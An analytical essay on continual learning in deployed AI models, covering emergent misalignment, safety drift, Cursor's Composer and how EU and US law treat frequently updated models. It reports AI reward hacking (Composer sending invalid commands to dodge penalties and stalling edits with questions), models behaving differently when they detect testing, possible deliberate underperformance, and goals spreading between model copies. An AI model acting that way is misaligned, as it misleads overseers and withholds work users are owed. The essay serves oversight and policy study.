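A little training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour well outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave violent or power-seeking answers to some unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from weakened refusals, in which a model becomes more willing to carry out harmful requests.

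The early figures overstated how common the effect was. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original rate of about 20% came from eight questions chosen for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 5,400 code examples and testing each model on 240 unfinished sentences, three times each. They compared models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code, to exclude the general side effects of fine-tuning. GPT-4o's misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points. Among the open models, only two showed the effect in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Both of the models that showed it twice had more than 200 billion weights, so the stability of most of the smaller models gives a frontier developer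 little reassurance.

Misalignment generally appeared after a model had learned most of the task. One training run lasted about 40 steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8, with no significant misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping training early.

That works for one-off fine-tuning, but the coding assistant's training has no final step. Its maker could keep training it for months past the point where further training stops being useful. Very small updates may help, though. When the researchers cut GPT-4o's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to 3% of its usual value, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance.

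Other results suggest that these remedies are incomplete. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules and found no strong run that preserved broad alignment while fitting the training data equally well. This is compatible with early stopping, which accepts a slightly worse fit. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that under hostile prompts, their early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

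*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects similar cases. In one study it cites, three common remedies lowered the rate of misalignment, but some triggers, including harmless prompts, still produced it. A model that has changed can therefore still pass a second test made of ordinary questions.

The training data doesn't have to be malicious either. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports misaligned answers after fine-tuning on two sets of non-malicious preferences. With aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned, and with crude toilet-related preferences, 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) were. An earlier study of deliberately misaligned code found a rate of 4.0%. All of these rates are low, and an automatic judge scored the answers, but a developer would find it hard to screen out every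 preference of this kind.

Shao and colleagues studied something closer to gradual learning. They had two 7-billion-parameter models set themselves coding problems and train on the solutions for 200 steps, and tested safety every ten steps. The share of safe answers declined gradually, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. These were small models without real users, so the decline may not be typical of a commercial product.

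### What one-off fine-tuning can and cannot show

Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the fine-tuning experiments as analogues of continual learning, and think gradual change gives the same failures more opportunities to appear. They also cite a harmless commercial example, in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. Such cases show that a narrow reward can have broad side effects, and that good scores on the trained task are no evidence that the model's other behaviour has stayed the same.

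These experiments can't establish how fast a product will change, because their training data is so different from a product's. In the insecure-code experiment, every example trained the model in the same bad habit. The coding assistant's users mostly accept ordinary, useful code, and one night's training may partly undo another's.

Suppose each nightly update moves a model's refusal rate by about 0.1 percentage points. If the direction is random and independent each night, the typical total after *n* nights is about 0.1√*n*. If it is always the same, the total is 0.1*n*. After 180 nights, this gives

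0.1 × √180 ≈ 1.3 points, or 0.1 × 180 = 18 points.

A one-off experiment can help estimate the size of one step, but it can't show which of these sums applies. The coding assistant's reward favours accepted exploit code over refusals every night, so the second sum fits its situation better, at least until users or developers resist the change.

Live learning also creates a feedback loop. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a system's answers affect what people ask it next, and so what it learns from. If the assistant becomes known for writing exploits, it may attract more users who want them. It could also correct itself if users complained about bad answers and the company rewarded it for avoiding them. Experiments that fine-tune on a fixed set of examples don't show which is more likely, because they have no such loop.

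### Products that already learn from use

Cursor uses such a loop commercially to train Composer. In each five-hour cycle, according to Jackson and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Before deployment, it runs automatic tests, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.

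In tests with users, the method increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The improvements are modest, and the company chose which measures to publish.

The model also twice learned to exploit its reward. In one case, Cursor had originally discarded examples in which Composer tried to use a tool with an invalid command. Composer learned to send invalid commands when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

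The other case was harder to notice. Composer wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Asking is often the right thing to do, but nothing in the reward limited it, and the rate of edits fell sharply. Cursor caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues think that live users make this kind of cheating harder to hide, because they notice when their work isn't getting done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. This is plausible for broken commands and missing edits, but much less convincing for insecure code that works or for a harmful request that the user wanted the model to fulfil. Users had also given GPT-4o's flattery good ratings before OpenAI withdrew the update.

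Apollo Research had difficulty testing Astra because it often recognised that it was being tested, and Composer presents the same problem. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently during training than in production.

Jackson and colleagues don't mention tests for dangerous capabilities in the five-hour cycle. Full tests of that kind could hardly fit. Anthropic's old policy aimed to finish comprehensive testing within about a month, and Apollo Research considered its three days with Astra short. These figures give a sense of scale, though neither is a measured duration for a complete assessment. If Cursor shipped a checkpoint every five hours, the tested model could be about 14 versions behind after three days of testing and 144 behind after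 30 days.

Each checkpoint is not necessarily dangerously different from the last. The published faults in Composer concerned reliability, and Cursor corrected them. But the company found them by watching particular measures, such as how often the model edited code. A change in something it wasn't measuring could have lasted much longer.

### Could a system's values change?

Besides changes in a system's behaviour, such as its refusals and failure rates, some researchers worry about a deeper change in the goals behind that behaviour. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this might happen after deployment. It relies mostly on argument, and the experiments above support some parts much better than others.

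A deployed system can move away from what was tested if it keeps learning after release, when developers have less control over what it learns from. They can remove training tasks that encourage bad behaviour before release, but afterwards the model learns from whatever is rewarded in its job, much as a salesperson paid on commission may become more manipulative. The customer-service agent that learned to give refunds is consistent with this explanation, and emergent misalignment shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Neither result proves that a model will acquire lasting goals of its own.

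Another route is reflection. An agent that has to reconcile conflicting instructions, such as to be helpful and to avoid harm, may look for a simpler principle that covers both and then apply it in ways its developers never intended. The post compares this to a person who starts with ordinary moral views and becomes a utilitarian. A system that learns could keep such a principle after the conversation ends. The post offers analogies and reasoning for this route but no experiment, and it notes that other researchers disagree with its view of what would trigger it.

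The remaining route is spread between copies of a model. If many copies share a memory or learn from one another's outputs, a goal that one of them acquires could reach the rest. The post argues that goals involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give a copy a reason to pass them on. There is some indirect evidence, though both examples depended on human action. People have already reposted prompts that recreate particular chatbot personalities, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which misalignment passed from one model to another when researchers trained the second on the first's outputs.

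A less speculative concern in the paper is that a model would keep gaining experience after the safety work, and that experience could undo it. Developers could test the model with invented memories, but it would be hard to imitate months of connected work, in which each memory depends on earlier ones.

Continual learning could also make some problems easier to correct. If developers saw a system misbehave in a new situation, they could retrain it quickly. If it stored what it learned as text, monitors could read its memories as well as its answers. The authors expect the risks to be much lower with this kind of memory, and with limits on how far a system can move from the tested version. They think companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release systems whose learning is both unlimited and unreadable. Cursor's Composer already comes fairly close to being such a system. Its changes are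 in the weights, where nobody can simply read them, and Cursor describes no fixed limit on how far they can accumulate, although the company chooses the rewards and tests every checkpoint.

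## When does a changed model count as a new one?

Cursor replaces Composer's weights as often as every five hours but keeps the product's name. Many duties in safety frameworks and AI laws begin with a new model, so a company that updates a model this often needs to know when the updated version counts as new. Under EU guidance, a developer's own updates never create a new model, but the duties attached to the original model continue. The American state laws treat a "substantially modified" version much like a new model, and the developer largely decides what that phrase means.

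To compare the laws, suppose the coding assistant's maker trained the underlying model itself, and the model is large and general enough for all the laws to apply.

### EU law and the single lifecycle

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, such as testing for serious dangers and reporting incidents. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

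Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle starts with its large pretraining run. Any later development by the provider, before or after release, is part of "the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". The Commission chose this broad reading because developers compress, distil and merge models, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The coding assistant would therefore be the same model on day 180 as on day 0, even if it had stopped refusing to write malware.

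The provider still has to keep the model's documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and its power to impose fines was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

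A model can also enter the stricter class without becoming a new model. Suppose the assistant's training before release used 9 × 10²⁴ operations and each nightly update uses 10²². The total reaches 10²⁵ after

(10 × 10²⁴ − 9 × 10²⁴) / 10²² = 100 nights.

The European Commission expects providers below the limit to keep monitoring their computation throughout the model's lifecycle, and to notify it within two weeks of reaching the limit. It also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the company couldn't be confident that the model crossed the limit on night 100 rather than night 1. The Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributes to a model's capabilities, which suggests that nightly training counts. There is some doubt, because the Act's preamble refers to computation that improves a model "prior to deployment".

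### When another company does the updating

A different test applies if one company modifies another's model, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open model. The European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, it uses whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that this test never applies to the original developer.

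For many large language models, the guidelines approximate training computation as

C ≈ 6*PD*,

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. An update usually leaves *P* unchanged, so the test mostly compares amounts of data. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit is 5 trillion. A company that trains on 10 billion tokens a night would reach it after 500 nights.

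The Commission's guidelines don't specify whether 500 nightly updates are one modification or 500. If they are separate, each uses only 0.2% of the limit, and the company never becomes a provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test, which it describes as forward-looking. It chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more computation, and because it didn't want to discourage people from modifying small models.

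### What the EU Code of Practice requires between releases

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Under the Code, one model can have many versions, which may differ in their weights, tools or safeguards. The provider's Model Report, a kind of system card for the regulator, describes the versions on the market and how their risks differ.

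Providers that sign the Code also run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's lifecycle. These can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Each provider chooses when to run them and justifies the choice in its safety framework. The choice can be based on time, training computation, the number of users or the tools a model can use. The assistant's maker could test every night or every month, and would have to look more closely if the results gave it reason to.

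A provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Changes are judged against the case in the report, so small ones should add up until the next update. One possible ground is a material change in a model's capabilities or "propensities" (behavioural tendencies). That would arguably cover an assistant that had become more willing to write exploits but no better at it, a change that several company frameworks could miss.

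Under the European Commission's Code, the deadline for updating the report depends on how the change came about. If a "deliberate change" makes the update necessary, the provider must finish the new report and a full risk assessment before users get the changed model. Otherwise, the provider has a reasonable time after it learns why the report needs updating. Nightly learning doesn't fit either case well, because the provider deliberately runs every model update but doesn't choose everything the model learns from it.

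If the company treats a material nightly change as deliberate, it has to hold the update back for a full assessment. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so nightly updates would stop for about a month. If the company treats the change as accidental, users may already have the riskier version during the assessment. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems settle some changes in advance, as medical-device law does, but the Code has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

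The Code also requires a provider to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. One applies if a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it has the means to do) "have not changed". A model that learns every night could hardly qualify. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a looser version of this exception, which applies unless capabilities have *materially* changed.

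Another exception covers a provider that will release a more capable model within a month. The assistant's maker can't rely on this exception every month, because under the Commission's single-lifecycle rule, tomorrow's version of the assistant isn't a new model.

The remaining exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference must normally have gone through a full assessment, so a provider can't easily compare each night's version only with the previous night's. The newer model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin. The provider may ignore minor increases in capability if they don't materially increase the risk, but the Code doesn't give numerical thresholds for "minor" or "negligible".

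### "Substantially modified" versions in American law

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report can be part of a system card. A developer whose annual revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

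SB 53 requires a new report when a model is "substantially modified", but it doesn't define the phrase. A large developer must describe in its published safety framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. It must follow that framework, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish reports, but they don't have to write a framework, so they needn't explain how they apply the phrase.

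Letting a developer define what counts as a new model has some advantages. The developer knows more about its updates than a legislature does, and it can improve the definition without waiting for a new law. But it can also choose a definition that its updates will never meet. Depending on the definition it chose, the company behind the coding assistant could have to write 180 reports in six months or none.

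Like OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, the California Legislature also left open which version a developer should compare an update with. The law does not specify whether changes to instructions, filters or stored memories count as modifications of the model. A transparency report has to include the model's release date, which is easy to give for an ordinary product but not for one whose weights change every day.

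SB 53 probably doesn't cover a company that continues to train someone else's model. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more computing power than a set limit. A company could therefore retrain an open frontier model every few hours without having to produce a report, unless its own training was extremely large.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same phrase, requiring a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it as SB 315 in early July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties on safety frameworks and audits begin on 1 January 2028.

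Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor might be able to check whether a developer has consistently applied its own definition of a substantial modification. This would be better than self-assessment, but the audits are annual, and a model that learns every night would change about 365 times between them.

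New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "substantially harmonized". If that extends to this clause, the developer of a model updated daily would face much the same duty in New York as in California, and the same uncertainty about when it applies.

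Another Illinois bill, *SB3444*, contains a more precise comparison. It would exempt a developer from certain requirements if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee a "material difference" in capabilities or risks between a model and one it has already evaluated. Because the baseline is an evaluated model, small updates don't reset it. But the developer only has to predict whether there will be a difference, and a company might honestly fail to foresee that rewarding accepted suggestions would gradually make the model refuse less often.

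### Possible rules for numbering versions

A developer that has to write its own definition could count every change to the weights as a new version, count only large changes, or declare a new version at fixed intervals.

Counting every change as a new model is the easiest rule to apply. The company can run each saved checkpoint through a cryptographic hash function, which produces a short code that changes if even one weight does. This works well for identifying a model, but it becomes unworkable if every new version needs a full assessment. A company that saved a checkpoint every five hours would produce about 1,750 versions a year.

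A company could respond by publishing 1,750 nearly identical reports. Much of the information in a California transparency report, such as the supported languages and intended uses, would stay the same, so software could fill in most of it. Readers would then struggle to find the few updates that mattered. The company could also avoid creating new versions by changing only the software around the weights, although such changes can matter a great deal, as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

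A company could save work on trivial updates by counting only large changes as new models, but it would have to decide how to measure size. Training computation is easy to record but is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o give misaligned answers by training it on only 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example had 500 tokens, the total would be 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 5-trillion-token limit in the earlier example. The distance the weights have moved is also a poor guide, because compressing a model can slightly alter nearly all of its weights with little effect on its answers, while a small, targeted change can remove many refusals.

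Measuring the size of a change by the model's behaviour makes more sense, though a company can still manipulate the result through its choice of test. Suppose an assistant refuses 95% of malware requests and 5% of harmless security questions on day 0. By day 180, it refuses 75% of the malware requests and 25% of the harmless questions. With equal numbers of each, the overall refusal rate is 50% on both days. A company that tracked only the overall rate would report no change, even though the assistant had become more dangerous and less useful.

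Chance can also produce a new version when the assistant's behavior hasn't changed. Suppose the company declares a new version whenever refusals of malware requests fall from 95% to 90% or lower, and tests the assistant every night on 100 randomly chosen requests. Even if its true refusal rate stays at 95%, there is about a 2.8% chance each night that it will refuse 90 or fewer. Over 180 nights, the company should expect about five false alarms. A larger test would prevent most of them but cost more to run.

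Assessing a model at fixed intervals makes the workload predictable. A developer could save and assess a version on the first day of every month, and treat all updates before the next assessment as part of that version. But this would miss any problem that appears and disappears between those dates. OpenAI released and withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o within a few days in late April 2025, so snapshots on 1 April and 1 May would both have missed it.

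A company could also exploit the timing of monthly assessments by making its riskiest change the day after one, or by serving an unusually cautious checkpoint on the day of the assessment. Keeping the same weights in service between assessments would prevent this, but the company would then be back to ordinary monthly releases and would lose the benefit of learning every night.

The company could combine these rules by using a label such as 3.147 for the 147th update since its third full assessment. The second number would identify the exact weights, and customers could see from the first which assessment the company was relying on. Only a full assessment should change the first number. Otherwise the company could run a quick test whenever the assistant came close to a limit, declare a new baseline and restart the count from zero.

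### Copies that learn separately

A label like 3.147 identifies a single model only if everyone uses the same one. Suppose the company instead gives each of 2,000 business customers a private copy of the assistant. The copies start from the same weights, but each learns every night from its customer's programmers. After 147 nights, there are 2,000 different models called 3.147, and testing one doesn't show how another behaves. A bank's copy might have become more cautious, while a security firm's might have learned to write exploits on request.

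Adding a customer's name to the label would make it unique, but the numbers would no longer show which copies were alike. Two copies at update 147 could differ more from each other than either does from the day-0 model. If the company later merged the best copies into one, the result would have several parents. A single sequence of numbers couldn't record that, so the company would need something closer to a family tree.

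Whether these copies are the same model depends on what "same" means. Under the European Commission's guidelines, their common origin makes them the same model if the company does the training itself. Their weights differ, so their fingerprints do too. Some may still behave alike, but the company can only find out by testing them.

Responsibility could also shift. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the customer supplies the data, but the developer usually keeps the weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If the customer controls them, the one-third test applies, and a single customer's nightly training would almost never reach the limit. The original provider would remain responsible for its own model, but nobody would become the provider of the modified copy.

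The European Commission's Code generally uses "model" to mean all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A dangerous private copy used by one company might not clearly fit any of these groups, though the list isn't exhaustive.

Testing a sample of the copies would help find a fault that many of them shared, but it is a poor way to find a rare one. If 20 of the 2,000 copies had become dangerous, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. The company would have to test about 280 copies for a 95% chance of including at least one, and the test would still have to detect the danger. The company could improve its chances by choosing copies that had changed most or that belonged to customers in sensitive fields, provided it knew which these were.

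Stored memory creates the same problem on a larger scale, because each user may have a separate set of notes even if the weights have one version number for everyone.

### Identifying what a user met

Suppose that on day 120 a programmer accepts a suggestion from the original assistant, the one with shared weights. The code contains a vulnerability, which attackers exploit on day 300. To investigate, the company has to find out which version of the assistant wrote the code and, if possible, why.

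The date alone may not identify the version. If the company installs each night's update on its servers one group at a time, some users will get the new weights several hours before others. The company may also be testing two versions on different users. A useful update log would therefore link each session to the exact system that served it.

| What to record | Entry for the session on day 120 | How it helps |
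|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Fingerprint of the previous checkpoint | Shows what the update changed |
| Update method | Version of the training program, rewards, learning rate and random settings | Lets investigators examine or repeat the update |
| Data received | The accepted and rejected suggestions used, in order, and any the company filtered out | May explain why behaviour changed |
| Resulting weights | Fingerprint and location of the saved checkpoint | Identifies the model that answered |
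| Memory contents | None; in a product with memory, the notes available and those retrieved | Shows what the system knew about the user |
| Instructions, tools and filters | The version of each in use | Separates a change in the model from one around it |
| Session details | Time, server, checkpoint, full request and answer, and sampling settings | Connects the user to the right system |

The company could try to reconstruct the day-120 weights by repeating the training. In simple form, each update is

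*w*ₜ = U(*w*ₜ₋₁, *D*ₜ, *s*ₜ),

where *w* stands for the weights, *D* for the data, *s* for the training settings, and U for the update method. Starting from day 0, the company would need the data and settings for all 120 nights. If it had lost one night's data, it couldn't reliably recreate any later checkpoint. Even with complete records, training on many processors at once can produce tiny rounding differences, which may grow over successive updates.

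Saving each checkpoint is much more reliable. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so 180 checkpoints take up 36 terabytes, which is manageable for a company that trains such models. Saving 180 full checkpoints for each of the 2,000 private copies would take up 72,000 terabytes. If each checkpoint of a private copy stored only a small set of extra weights, equal to 1% of the original model, the total would be 720 terabytes.

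Saved weights let the company study how the assistant behaved, and the training data can help explain why. The weights and the data may need different retention rules, because the data includes customers' code, which a customer may have the right to have deleted. If the company deletes that code, it can still run the saved weights but may never learn which examples caused the fault.

Even with the right checkpoint, investigators may not get the same answer again. If the assistant gives the faulty answer once in every 200 attempts, 100 attempts have about a 39% chance of producing it, and about 600 are needed for a 95% chance. If the original answer was saved, investigators can see what the user saw without reproducing it, but repeated attempts still help them estimate how many other users might have received something similar.

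The preamble to the European Commission's Code recognises the need to keep records before anything goes wrong, because information about a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the provider hears of it. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The final report includes a root cause analysis, with the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. A provider that had kept only its latest weights would have great difficulty producing this analysis.

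The California Legislature requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to identify which version of the model was running, though a developer that knows the version could include it voluntarily.

Neither law expressly requires a company to keep old weights. Under the European Commission's Code, providers keep incident records for at least five years. They keep descriptions of a model's architecture, integration into AI systems, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, but nobody could run the day-120 assistant from these descriptions.

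Each stored checkpoint is another copy that somebody could steal, which is a good reason not to keep them all forever. The Code requires providers to encrypt unreleased weights as appropriate and keep a register of every place they store them. A company could reduce the risk by keeping older checkpoints offline, or by deleting most of them after a set period. But that period has to be long enough to allow for incidents that are discovered late. If the assistant's maker deleted checkpoints after 90 days, the day-120 weights would be gone by day 210, three months before the attack.

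## What should trigger a re-evaluation?

A company that keeps its old checkpoints can investigate a faulty version after an accident. To find the fault sooner, it needs re-evaluation triggers, which are conditions set in advance for reopening an earlier assessment. Company frameworks and AI laws already use several, including six-month schedules and "material" changes in capability. The table compares seven triggers that the coding assistant's maker could use.

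| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses | Cost | How a developer could avoid it | When it would act on the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Lasting changes from any cause, if the full tests cover them | Problems that come and go between dates | Predictable, but sometimes wasted | Serve a cautious version on the day | Day 180, with a six-month interval |
| Added training compute | Large training runs | Cheap, targeted training; changes outside the weights | Almost nothing | Treat each update as a separate run | After 82 years |
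| New training data | A large or unusual intake of examples | Small harmful sets; data that looks harmless | Low for counting, higher for sorting by content | Define sensitive data narrowly | After 82 years if the company counts tokens, much sooner if it looks at content |
| Cheap capability tests | Gains in the abilities tested | Other abilities; greater willingness to do harm | Low per run | Use easy tests or poor prompts | About night 50, with a 20% limit on exploit problems |
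| Measured drift in behaviour | Changes in refusals, honesty or style | Rare failures; behaviour that differs under test | Moderate | Set a generous limit or keep moving the reference version | Depends on the limit |
| New tools or permissions | Changes around the model | Anything the model learns | Low | Split a big change into small ones | Never, because its tools stay the same |
| Incidents | Failures nobody thought to test for | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Low for the company, high for the victims | Define "incident" narrowly | After somebody reports harm |

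### Elapsed time

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that developers shouldn't wait to re-evaluate a model until they notice a jump in capability, because by then the jump may be too large for their safeguards. Developers can avoid this wait by re-evaluating at set intervals.

It is harder to say how long the interval should be. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, borrow an answer from factory quality control. If each evaluation is accurate and the system drifts at random between evaluations, the best interval is roughly

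*h* = √(2*c*/*κq*),

where *c* is the cost of an evaluation, *q* is the rate of drift and *κ* is how much it costs the company to be wrong about the system. If the system starts drifting four times as fast, the best interval halves. If one test costs 100 times as much as another, the company should run it a tenth as often. "Evaluate continuously" is the right answer only if testing is free or drift is infinitely fast.

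Zhang and Esposito also estimated the rate of drift for a real product, an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability changed substantially even between the updates the company logged. At that rate, an evaluation would be out of date after about five weeks, meaning that the uncertainty would be as large as the biggest change from any logged update. This suggests that six months is a long time between evaluations for a product that changes every night. However, the estimate is imprecise and depends on a few sudden shifts, and it concerns the quality of interviews, not dangerous abilities.

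The formula may also give too long an interval for the coding assistant, because it assumes random drift, but the assistant's reward pushes the model in the same direction every night.

*The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive releases of small open chat models from four families. The typical change from one release to the next was about 7 points on safety-related benchmarks and 13 on fairness-related ones. These results support a new audit after each materially new release. There is probably no single interval between audits that suits every model, but the study didn't test this.

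### Compute and training data

Suppose each nightly update to the coding assistant uses 0.01% of the computation that went into its original training. After *n* nights the total is 1 + 0.0001*n* times the original, so it reaches four times the original after

(4 − 1)/0.0001 = 30,000 nights,

or about 82 years. On day 180 it is only 1.8% above where it started. If the company copied the old Anthropic rule, with its fourfold and six-month conditions, but counted raw compute, only the calendar would ever act.

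Effective compute also includes gains from better algorithms, so the assistant could reach the fourfold limit much sooner. If one operation of well-aimed training improves exploit-writing as much as 100 operations of the original training did, the assistant reaches the limit after 300 nights. If the ratio is 1,000, it takes 30 nights. Nobody knows the ratio in advance, so the company has to infer it from test scores, which turns the compute trigger into a capability test.

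A recent commercial model suggests that a small training run can change a model a great deal. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe how Thomson Reuters continued training an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, for legal, tax and news work. The final training run took three weeks and, by their estimate, cost less than $450,000. They argue that it made up for as much as seven months of progress by the leading laboratories on a wide range of tasks. The whole project cost about $40 million, but most of that went to research and infrastructure that the company can reuse, so a second such model should cost much less. A regulator who looked only at the size of the final run would have little reason to expect such a large change.

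Counting new training tokens adds almost nothing to measuring compute, because the two rise in proportion when the number of weights is fixed. Like compute, the token count is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

Looking at what the data contains is more useful. Suppose that one in 1,000 accepted suggestions contains exploit code on day 0, and one in 200 does on day 60. The company can detect the increase before it trains on day 60's data and changes the weights. But it has to classify the data every night, and the classifier will miss exploit code that looks harmless. The experiments on aesthetic preferences and ordinary software tasks suggest that some of the most damaging data would get past the classifier.

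### Cheap tests of ability and behaviour

Developers use quick automatic tests as "leading indicators" of a jump in capability, according to the Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The tests include public benchmarks and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text, such as a set of biology papers. If scores rise much faster than usual in a risky field, the developer investigates further. Unexpectedly low scores can also call for more testing, because the model may be underperforming on purpose.

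How much a benchmark score must rise to trigger a re-evaluation depends on how close the model is to a capability threshold. A small gain may be important near the threshold, but a developer can ignore a modest one if the model is so far below it that even a large measurement error wouldn't matter. Many developers also set a performance increase or a time interval that triggers fuller testing, however distant the threshold seems. The Frontier Model Forum's reason for this is that benchmarks can miss a sudden new ability. A model that learns to operate a computer may need a separate assessment even if its benchmark scores fall.

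Capability tests would still miss a loss of refusals. Barez's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a limit on drift itself. A deployed model would have to stay within "some measurable distance" of its evaluated state, and moving too far would automatically trigger a re-evaluation. Barez doesn't specify how to measure the distance, and he says the idea is not fully developed.

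*RADE* (2026), a paper on running language models safely, offers one simple measure. The company sorts each response into a type, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. Drift is then the share of requests on which two versions choose different types:

*D* = Pr[*g*₁(*x*) ≠ *g*₂(*x*)],

where *g*₁(*x*) and *g*₂(*x*) are the two versions' choices for request *x*.

This can detect a change that an average misses. In the earlier example of an assistant that began refusing fewer malware requests and more harmless ones, the overall refusal rate stayed at 50%, but at least 20% of the choices changed. *D* doesn't show whether a change is for better or worse, and it can't detect a change within a type, such as an answer that used to contain secure code and now doesn't. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content of the answers as well.

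*D* is also rarely zero, even if nothing has changed, because models choose their words partly at random. If an assistant refuses each malware request with 95% probability, two runs of the same weights will disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of requests. The company first has to compare the reference version with itself to find out how much disagreement is normal.

### Which version should the company compare with?

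Suppose the company reopens its assessment if an update raises harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the assistant fulfils, by more than one percentage point. If fifty successive updates each add 0.2 points, none triggers a reassessment when compared with the version before it, though together they add ten points. The sixth update would have exceeded the limit if the company had compared it with the day-0 version.

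Medical statisticians call it bio-creep when a new drug almost as good as the last one gains approval, then another almost as good as that, until patients are taking something clearly worse than the original. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software. It tracked sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The simulation allowed an update to be up to five percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on the other.

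In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two, so every two updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version kept approving them, and the software ended up significantly worse on both measures. Policies that compared each update with every previously approved version largely prevented this while still approving most of the good updates.

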